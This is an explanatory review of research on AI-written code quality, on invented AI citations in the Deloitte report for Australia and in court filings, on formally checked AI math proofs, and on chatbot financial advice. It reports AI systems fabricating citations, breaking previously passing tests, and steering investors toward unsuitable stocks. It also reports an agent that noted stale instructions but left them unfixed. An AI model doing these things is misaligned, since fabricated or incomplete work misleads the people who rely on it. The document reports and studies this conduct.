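| GitHub Copilot | 96.1% | 0.65 (0.46–0.95) | 12.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 93.2% | 0.83 (0.47–1.22) | 6.1% |
| Devin | 88.6% | 1.06 (0.41–2.08) | 14.5% |
| Claude Code | 81.8% | 0.93 (0.14–1.95) | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 77.2% | 0.38 (0.15–3.70) | 11.4% |
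| People | 91.7% | 1 (baseline) | 11.5% |

Cursor's figures are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Its code has the lowest survival at three weeks but also the lowest hazard ratio, which would make it the longest-lasting. The data contain only 44 Cursor pull requests, and in *Will It Survive?*, where each pull request counts once, Cursor's hazard ratio is 1.81. Claude Code's figures are almost as uncertain.

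The revert rates rest on larger samples. Compared with human changes, projects reverted Codex's about half as often and Devin's somewhat more often, and both differences were significant. But Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file each pull request changed most, and those commits may have undone someone else's work on that file. Many of the Codex changes also came from projects with no human changes in the comparison, and Codex users may have given it safer tasks.

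Kraishan's security results also differ from Xia and Miller's. Pattern matching found at least one suspicious construct, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as the other groups'. Xia and Miller used a more thorough scanner, counted warnings per line and covered a later period, any of which could explain the disagreement.

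### Who does the repairs

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also submitted 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to it. That seems to conflict with *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which found that people made 83% of later commits to files created by agents. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code.

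The results differ in large part because Sawada and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues counted every kind of change, including new features, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only confirmed repairs. Their partial sample of human pull requests probably also raises the agents' share.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that Codex's commits usually appear under the developer's own name. This causes an error in the opposite direction, because a study that identifies authors from commits will credit some of Codex's work to people. Xia and Miller's figure falls between the extremes. They found that people made slightly more than half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents. Their method also depends on visible signs of agent use, so the true human share may be lower.

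Agents sometimes change their own merged code to continue a task rather than to repair the code. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within about three days of the merge. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these changes and found that 14 continued the original work or moved on to the next in a series of similar tasks, so the maintainer had merged one part of a longer job.

### Why a surviving line need not be a good line

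Sawada and colleagues compared 508 agent-created files with 508 human-created files from the same projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human files. Over the whole period, 11.7% of commits to the agents' files were bug fixes, compared with 16.8% for the human files, the opposite of what Xia and Miller's results would suggest.

These figures could mean that the agents' code was better. But Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some files may never run in production. Someone has to encounter a bug before it can be fixed, so bad code that nobody uses will get fewer fixes than heavily used code whose faults are found.

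The type of file also matters. In *Will It Survive?*, 35.6% of the lines from supervised agents were in test files, compared with 24.1% of human lines, and developers change test code less often. Adjusting for file type and each file's history raised the supervised agents' hazard ratio from 0.76 to 0.81, so these factors explain part of their apparent advantage. The adjusted ratio still doesn't measure whether anyone was using the code.

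A line can also survive with a known type of fault, such as the web request without a time limit that Liu and colleagues found still in place. A line that disappears quickly may have done its job. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that agents make it easy to write exploratory code with a short but useful life.

These studies offer little evidence that projects quickly throw agent code away. Copilot's code, at least, seems to last longer than human code in the same projects. Agent code more likely than not needs more repairs than human code, since Xia and Miller found this and so did Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, using different methods. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and Sawada and colleagues' figures point the other way. Nobody has measured how heavily each piece of code was used, so a low repair rate is not yet evidence of quality. Most of the code dates from 2025, and much better agents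 have since replaced the ones that wrote it.

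## Experiments in which one coding agent builds on another's code

Studies of merged code cannot fully separate the quality of the code from how heavily people used it. An experiment can separate them by assigning the same follow-up task on two versions of the same code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with four AI models. Three of the four completed fewer tasks when they built on agent-written code, even though that code had passed all the existing tests.

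### How CodeThread works

The method, called CodeThread, starts from existing benchmarks for coding agents. Each benchmark task contains a real project, a request such as a bug report, and tests that show whether a change fulfils the request. CodeThread turns it into two tasks:

1. The researchers delete the contents of certain working functions, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. A language model describes what the missing functions should do, and a coding agent writes them again.
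3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed. It must also still fail the tests for the benchmark's request, since otherwise there would be nothing left to do.
4. An agent carries out the request twice, once on the original human code and once on the agent's version, and the same tests judge both results.

A maintainer who ran the tests after step 3 would have seen two versions that worked equally well, so any gap between them at step 4 is a consequence that surfaced only later.

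Patel and colleagues started with 1,377 tasks from 78 projects in ten programming languages. For 406 of them, the rewritten code of all four models met the conditions in step 3. Adding up the results for those 406 tasks gives these totals:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −25 (−6.2 points) |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
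| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −39 (−9.6 points) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −25 (−6.2 points) |

The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has long edits across several files. In four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents did as well or better on agent code. The largest gain, 6.2 points for Claude, was on a benchmark with only 16 tasks, so it amounts to one task, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop there amounts to two.

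The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

Each model tried each version only once, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so some of the differences are luck. Across all the tasks that qualified for at least one model, the two attempts had different outcomes in 454 cases, and the attempt on human code succeeded in 64.3% of them. Luck alone should have produced a roughly even split.

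### Why complexity scores missed the difference

Patel and colleagues tested whether four standard measures of the code predicted which attempt would succeed, using the 405 cases with complete data. The measures were the number of paths through the code, how deeply its conditions are nested, how many symbols it uses and how many statements it has. None of them predicted the outcome when measured on the rewritten functions. But the estimates are imprecise. For the number of paths, the odds ratio was 0.92 with an interval from 0.53 to 1.61, so complexity could still have a moderate effect.

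Differences in input validation or error handling were better predictors. When the agent's code differed from the human code in either, the odds that only the attempt that built on the human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (interval 1.15 to 2.92).

A complexity score would miss this. In Python, for example, `prices["EUR"]` stops with an error if `prices` has no entry for the euro, while `prices.get("EUR", 0)` returns zero. The two are about equally long and complex, and both pass any test in which the price exists. The difference matters once someone adds a feature that relies on the error.

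Something similar happened with the C function `clusterManagerMoveSlot`. When an operation fails, the human-written version returns zero, which reports the failure to the calling code. The agent's version instead prints the error and continues if the error message contains certain keywords. The agent that carried out the next task left this behaviour in place, and a test for that task failed.

Such differences explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a language model to examine 262 cases in which the attempt that built on human code succeeded, the attempt that built on agent code failed, and the agent's code differed from the human's in more than style. The difference remained in full in the final code in 86% of cases, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 21%. Most of the other failures remain unexplained.

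The comparison also favours human code in one respect, because the later tests come from projects that contained the human code. In one Python example, the human function rejects a call with two lists, the agent's function accepts it, and a later test expects the rejection. Accepting the lists is not necessarily worse design, but it is a real drawback in an established project, where other code may depend on the old behaviour. In a new project, it may do no harm.

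### Newer models and earlier tests

A later experiment found no clear disadvantage to building on an agent's code rather than developers' code, once the agent's code passed the earlier tests. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. They ran GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in five coding systems. Each system attempted the second and third changes starting from the developers' earlier code and, separately, from its own.

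Over 1,996 such pairs, agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on the developers' code. But in 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed tests for an earlier change that were hidden from the agents. Pan and colleagues then looked at the 619 pairs in which the agent's code passed all earlier tests and did not already fulfil the next request. In these pairs, agents completed the new task without breaking anything earlier in 57.0% of attempts on their own code and 54.3% on the developers' code, a difference that was not significant.

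This seems to contradict CodeThread, where all the agent code had passed its tests. Task size may partly explain the difference. In Pan and colleagues' sequences, the developers' changes had a median length of 17 lines, whereas CodeThread's largest drop came on long edits across several files. Better models may also write code that is easier to extend. Pan and colleagues point out that the models may have seen the developers' code in training, which would make that code easier for them to work with. The same could be true of CodeThread.

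Even in this experiment, passing the earlier tests did not guarantee that code was safe to build on. One task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which had dropped some names the library used. The developer defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places involved in the task. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Code that the project added later relied on the shared definitions, so eight of ten tests failed when that code was added to the agent's version.

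### Longer chains of changes

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs from scratch and extend them over three to eight stages. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a code-search tool that at first handles only Python and later has to support other languages. An agent that ties its design to Python has to rewrite much of it later.

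None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. This standard is strict because an early fault counts again at each later stage until the agent repairs it. Counting only the new tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few large functions. They give each function the weight

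complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which weighs 160, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 160 / 240, or 67%.

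Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. In one, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent repeated nearly identical code for each of seven options. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. But no human developers attempted the benchmark's problems, so part of this gap may come from differences in the kind of program. The benchmark also doesn't show that erosion caused the later failures, and the weak results for complexity in CodeThread are a reason to be cautious about assuming it did.

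*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from human-written code instead. Each of its 100 tasks covers part of a real project's history, on average 71 commits over 233 days. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and another agent changes the code to meet them.

The score gives more weight to later rounds. If aᵢ is the progress towards the target after round i, measured by the number of passing tests, the score is

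(γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ),

where N is the number of rounds, n = N, and a γ above 1 favours lasting progress. Suppose one agent stands at 60%, 50% and 40% after three rounds, and another at 40%, 50% and 60%. Both average 50%, but with γ = 2 they score 46% and 54%.

In SWE-CI, most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. However, coding agents normally run tests, and the instructions forbade this, so the results probably overstate how often agents break working code in practice. SWE-CI also lacks CodeThread's comparison with human code at each step, and a low score may only mean that a task was hard.

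On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models did better than the human developers on a check of surface conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. Agent code can therefore look tidy to a reviewer even when its structure is more complicated.

### When people take over the code

All of these experiments use agents for the later work. Human developers might notice an odd error handler and fix it, or they might struggle with code that an agent can easily follow. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could extend AI-assisted code in a controlled trial with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers.

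Borg and colleagues had 76 developers add a feature to a small Java web application, 39 of them with an AI assistant. They then randomly assigned 75 other developers to extend one of the resulting versions without AI. Those extending AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The difference was not significant, and the interval estimate ran from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. Code quality after the second task was also similar, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a ten-point scale from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

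The trial gives no sign that AI assistance made the code harder for people to extend, but it could have missed a moderate slowdown. It took place in late 2024, and the developers mostly used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT and could correct the code as they went. None of them handed the whole first task to an autonomous agent, so the results don't contradict CodeThread. Nobody has yet run the same trial with code that an agent wrote alone.

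### Will newer models repay the debt?

Some developers argue that none of this matters much because better models will soon clean up the code. *Negative-interest tech debt* (Duffield, 2026) compares the growing effort of fixing bad code to interest on a loan. If AI improves fast enough, a bad design may take less effort to fix in six months than today, even after more code has come to depend on it, which would make the interest rate negative. Graham, in *Stop worrying about technical debt*, expects future models to find the faults that current ones miss, but Duffield calls relying on such improvement a gamble.

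Waiting to make a repair saves money only if the price of the same work falls faster than the amount of work grows. Suppose a repair would cost $1,000 today. In a year, a better model can do the same work for half the price, but three times as much code depends on the faulty part. If the work grows in proportion, the repair now costs $1,500. The team also has to put up with the fault in the meantime.

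The blog One Happy Fellow predicts that teams will use each new model to write even more code, until no model can repair the result. James Shore, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that a team that doubles its output has to halve the cost of maintaining each piece of code to keep its total maintenance cost the same.

The experiments give the optimists some support. In SWE-CI, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, but in SlopCodeBench, whether newer models did better depended on the company. The table below also gives verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code.

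| | Stages with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's models wrote cleaner code with each release, while Anthropic's did not. Prompting also made code cleaner. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of stages with every test passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

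In Pan and colleagues' experiment, when agents started from their own code and it already failed earlier tests, they ended with all tests passing only 1.9% of the time. In one case, an agent asked to extend an existing function read its own faulty code and reused the faulty logic. The agents could not see the failing tests and nobody had asked them to look for old faults, so the result reflects how often they repair such faults unprompted, not whether they can.

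*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes similar behaviour with outdated instructions for coding agents. In 22 of 120 runs in one test, the agent pointed out other outdated parts of the file in its final report but left them unchanged, often explaining that they were unrelated to the bug it was fixing. A maintainer who checks only whether the bug is gone, without reading the report, will not know to ask for those repairs.

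Some teams already depend on agents for repairs. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described handing bugs back to the AI when people could not understand the code, then running tests to check the fix. Those tests catch only the problems they cover, and the existing tests had missed all the differences that CodeThread uncovered.

Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these experiments, and the gaps may have shrunk. The experiments did not directly test the optimists' argument, because they had agents extend code without asking them to clean it up. A direct test would give an older model's code to a current model and ask it to find and repair the faults. Relying on future models for repairs is also safer for some faults than for others. A tangled function can often wait a year for an easier repair, but a missing input check may let an attacker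 in before then.

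## The Deloitte report for the Australian government: errors found after publication

In the CodeThread experiment, faults in agent-written code got past every existing test. The faults in a 2025 report by the consultancy Deloitte were much easier to find. The report cited books and articles that don't exist, and anyone who had looked them up would have noticed.

Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions for their welfare payments. Deloitte's main task was to check the code of the framework's IT system against legislation and policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to a government procurement notice cited by CFO Dive. Some news reports, such as Paoli (2025), give the same price in US dollars, as $290,000. Most of the dates below come from papers that the Department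 of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) and the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom-of-information law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | The employment department engages Deloitte |
| 4 July 2025 | Date of the final report |
| August 2025 | The department publishes the report |
| 22 August 2025 | A journalist asks about four of the sources |
| 2 September 2025 | Deloitte tells the Department of Finance that AI contributed to the errors |
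| 8 September 2025 | The employment department asks for its final payment back |
| 26 September 2025 | Deloitte delivers a corrected version |
| 3 October 2025 | The department publishes the corrected version |
| 3 February 2026 | The department replaces it with a version containing further corrections |

Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) gives July as the month of publication, but that is the date on the Deloitte report. The welfare organisation ACOSS (2025) responded to the "new report" in August, a week after the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the same system.

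### The invented sources

An academic, whom Storyboard18 identifies as Christopher Rudge, noticed the errors and contacted the *Australian Financial Review*. A journalist at the newspaper then sent the department a list of four works cited in the report. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The third was an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and the fourth was a real article by Terry Carney cited under a false title.

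Five days later the journalist asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case over robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Deloitte had misspelled the judge's name and attributed a quotation to the judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order has no paragraphs with those numbers and does not contain the quotation.

Deloitte at first planned to tell the press that the content of each cited article was accurate and that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources. By 2 September its account had changed. In its letter to the Department of Finance, it wrote that shortly before issuing the report, staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations. They had reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

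There were therefore two sign-offs. Deloitte's team accepted the AI's citations, and the department then accepted the team's report.

The corrected version disclosed one use of AI, but not the use that had caused the errors. *Deloitte AI report* (2025) describes a new passage in the methodology about a tool that was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran on the department's own computing account. Deloitte had used the tool to analyse the system's code, with the department's consent. In its letter with the corrected version, Deloitte listed this disclosure among the changes but did not mention the AI that had worked on the citations.

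### Why nobody looked them up

On 1 July, three days before the report was due, a department official emailed Deloitte a list of broken links in 11 footnotes, along with some missing page numbers. But the invented books and articles had no links in the published report, so a search for broken links would have missed them.

After the journalist's questions, the department compared the references with their sources one by one. It flagged about a third of the roughly 140 entries in the final report. Many of the problems were small, such as a missing co-author or a wrong report number. For 21 entries, however, staff could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist. Some of these may cite real but unpublished documents, and several cite the same invented book.

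A much smaller check would probably have been enough. If an official had picked 20 of the 140 entries at random before accepting the report, the chance of including at least one of the 21 would have been about 97%. With 10 entries, it would have been about 81%. At ten minutes each, checking 20 entries takes a little over three hours.

Two web addresses in the report were also visible warning signs. They ended in stray site names joined by plus signs and numbers, probably left over from a chatbot's source labels.

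Checking the footnotes would have taken little effort, so the department more likely missed the errors because it trusted Deloitte. It had paid for an independent assurance review and, as its deputy secretary Tania Rishniw later wrote, had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". Its officials also had little time, since the email of 1 July asked for the department's comments by the end of the next day. They had no particular reason to suspect the footnotes, because a consultant who cites a book has usually seen it, and a reviewer expects wrong page numbers rather than books that don't exist. That expectation fails when AI completes the citations, but Deloitte had not told the department that it had used AI this way. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

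Disclosing the use of AI might have prompted the department to check a sample, but it could still have missed the errors. Deloitte's own team missed them even though it knew about the AI and had been trained to compare its output with source material.

### Do the findings still stand?

In the corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte maintained that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible for the review of the IT system, since comparing code with legislation does not depend on academic articles. Rudge also stopped short of calling the whole report illegitimate, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* (2025).

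The replacement references are less reassuring. Six footnotes had cited various pages of one invented Crawford book, and the department's checklist shows that Deloitte replaced all six with the same real book chapter. Deloitte replaced Adams's supposed article on lessons from the social security system with a real article by her about the structure of the information commissioner's office. It looks as if someone wrote the claims first and looked for support afterwards. The claims may still be true, but a real source on a different subject does little to support them.

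The Carney article does exist, but the journalist objected that Carney argues against the kind of rigid conditions that Deloitte's proposed design might produce. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic in nature" and that a modular system could make it easier to treat people individually. To judge that dispute, the department would have had to read the article, not just confirm through a library search that it existed.

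### What the department could recover

In a letter that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She argued that this payment had depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte repaid it, about 22% of the contract price. The department also got a corrected report but had to replace that version as well, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

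The department might have had a weaker claim under the US acceptance rules, because the invented sources would probably have counted as a patent defect. In Australia, the terms of the last payment gave the department some leverage after sign-off, and the press coverage probably helped.

Deloitte's chief executive apologised in a letter and accepted that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). The partner responsible was leaving by December, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and officials could still seek more money if Deloitte had breached the supplier code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) adds that the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers.

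The Department of Finance learned of the errors from the media, according to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. In October the department asked Deloitte what it had done to ensure that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", and wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year. An academic who knew the literature had noticed the faulty references, which might otherwise have stayed in the report indefinitely.

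### Invented citations in court

Someone is more likely to look up invented citations when they appear in a legal brief, because the opposing side gains by discrediting the brief and the judge needs to know whether the cited cases support it. If AI drafted the brief, the lawyer signs off on it at filing, and the fault is discovered afterwards in front of the court.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). In July 2025 it had 206 (NPR, 2025).

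That is more than a tenfold increase in 15 months. But the total also rises when more people use AI for filings, when opponents and judges check more carefully, and when judges address the problem in writing, so the increase does not mean that AI invents citations ten times as often. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more cases. A case never enters the database if both sides overlook the false citation or settle before anyone checks it.

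In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the New York judge Linda Kevins warns that such errors waste opponents' and courts' time and money, and may harm the reputation of judges credited with invented opinions. The client doesn't always lose. AFP describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training, but still granted part of the motion. Charlotin knows of lawyers who won despite the invented material because they were right on the merits.

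Some courts now try to have citations checked at filing rather than afterwards. A rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that they cite them accurately. Filers who use specialised software still need to check, since research cited by the library found that legal research tools which retrieve real documents still produced false or misleading answers 17–33% of the time. A search can confirm that a case exists, but someone who understands both the case and the argument has to check that the case supports it.

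### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can check the whole argument before the work is handed over. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

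OpenAI had warned in the release that results without a formal proof might contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, points out that none of the three withdrawn papers did.

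An author who uses Lean writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules, so the reader doesn't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it. That matters when a proof is too long for anyone to read, as with the 13 million lines that Anthropic's AI produced for Fermat's Last Theorem. But when Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine that proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and he needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

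OpenAI chose to publish before every proof was in Lean, and promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. Such proofs are also becoming easier to produce. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper.

What Lean cannot establish is whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

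for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. It is more dangerous to accidentally add a condition that no number can meet, because the theorem then becomes trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof that doesn't establish the intended result.

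The code may also prove less than the paper claims. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the computer had checked the main result.

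Some objections are not about correctness, so Lean cannot resolve them. In August 2026, mathematicians accused OpenAI of falling short of academic standards in earlier papers, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

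An expert can often compare the formal theorem with the intended one quickly, but not always. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Confirming that the theorem is stated correctly would mean reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and Lean would then have rejected any proof of it.

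## Financial advice from chatbots: satisfied clients and unsuitable portfolios

Unlike the accuracy of a footnote or a formal proof, the return on a savings plan cannot be checked before the client accepts the advice, because it depends on what markets do afterward. About half of adults in the US and the UK say they use chatbots for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026).

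### Small differences and long delays

Suppose two people each save 500 a month, and one earns 5% a year while the other earns 3.5%. With monthly interest at an annual rate r, each has the following amount after n months:

500 × ((1 + r/12)ⁿ − 1) / (r/12)

| Time | Savings at 5% | Savings at 3.5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6,139 | 6,097 | 42 |
| 10 years | 77,600 | 71,700 | 5,900 |
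| 20 years | 205,500 | 173,400 | 32,100 |
| 35 years | 568,000 | 411,000 | 157,000 |

After a year, the gap is less than a tenth of one monthly deposit. By the time it is large, the client is close to retirement and can do little about it.

Real returns also vary, and a portfolio with a higher expected return usually carries more risk. Advice to aim for 5% is therefore not automatically better than advice to accept 3.5%, especially for someone who needs the money soon. Suppose the riskier portfolio earns 1.5 percentage points more per year on average, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the yearly gaps are independent and normally distributed, the riskier portfolio does worse in about 44% of single years, and its average return over 35 years is lower about 19% of the time. One person's outcome cannot prove that the advice was good or bad.

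### How regulators judge advice without waiting

Regulators deal with this by judging advice on what the adviser knew or should have known when giving it. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms in the UK, says in *Suitability of investments* that suitability is about how well an investment matches the customer's needs and circumstances, and "is not about how well an investment performs". The ombudsman looks at those circumstances at the time of the advice, and considers later changes only if the adviser could reasonably have foreseen them.

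eCFR's *Regulation best interest* requires US brokers to act in a customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made". When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule, it said it would assess brokers' conduct as of that time "(and not in hindsight)", as quoted in National Law Review's *Regulation Best Interest*. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* lists what an adviser should generally find out, including the client's age, income, debts, investment horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. An adviser who cannot get enough of this information should generally decline to advise.

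For a risky investment to be suitable, the client must be able to bear a loss as well as willing to take the risk. The ombudsman is sceptical when a firm has recorded an "adventurous" attitude to risk for a customer with modest means, little experience and a need for stable income. Advising such a customer to put everything into one stock is unsuitable even if the stock later doubles.

Costs are easier to judge in advance than returns. SEC staff expect advisers to consider the likely effect of costs over the client's whole time horizon. If a yearly fee cut a saver's return from 5% to 3.5%, the saver would lose the same 157,000 without taking any less risk.

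These rules often do not apply to chatbots. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. In an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it, 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, 32% expected compensation from an official scheme if acting on AI advice went badly, and 38% were happy to make an investment decision based on AI output alone.

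In July 2026, a review led by the FCA's Sheldon Mills recommended examining whether tools such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under financial regulation (The News International, *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules*, 2026). In October, the FCA urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' guidance clear (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). But its head of consumer investments said the FCA would not press for new legislation (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). For now, people who ask a general-purpose chatbot how to invest usually have to judge for themselves whether the answer is suitable.

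### Can clients tell good advice from bad?

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 64 people at their university and obtained usable data from 60. Each participant read a short description of an investor, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends, and played that investor in conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model well behind the best ones at the time.

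The chatbot first asked about the investor's preferences. It then discussed four stocks, one at a time, and the participant ranked them by how much they would want to invest in each. In one experiment, 29 participants compared a generic advisor with a personalised one that had a summary of the investor's preferences. In another, 31 participants compared two personalised advisors, one instructed to be extroverted and agreeable, the other to be conscientious and more reserved.

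A financial expert had already given each stock one point for each of the investor's three preferences that it met. Takayanagi and colleagues scored the advice by how closely the participant's ranking matched the expert's, using Spearman's rank correlation. For four stocks without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/10,

where d is the difference between a stock's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random ones average 0. A participant who puts the best stock third but keeps the others in order scores 0.4. The score measures suitability, so what the stocks later earned plays no part in it.

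| Advisor | All participants | Most preferences captured | Half or fewer captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Participants ranked the stocks better with the personalised advisor than with the generic one, but the improvement was statistically significant only where the chatbot had correctly identified most of the investor's preferences. Where it had not, the rankings were worse than random. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot steered those participants towards the wrong stocks. That may be right, but some participants confused basic concepts such as growth stocks and value stocks, which could have spoiled both the first conversation and the final ranking even if the chatbot's advice did no harm.

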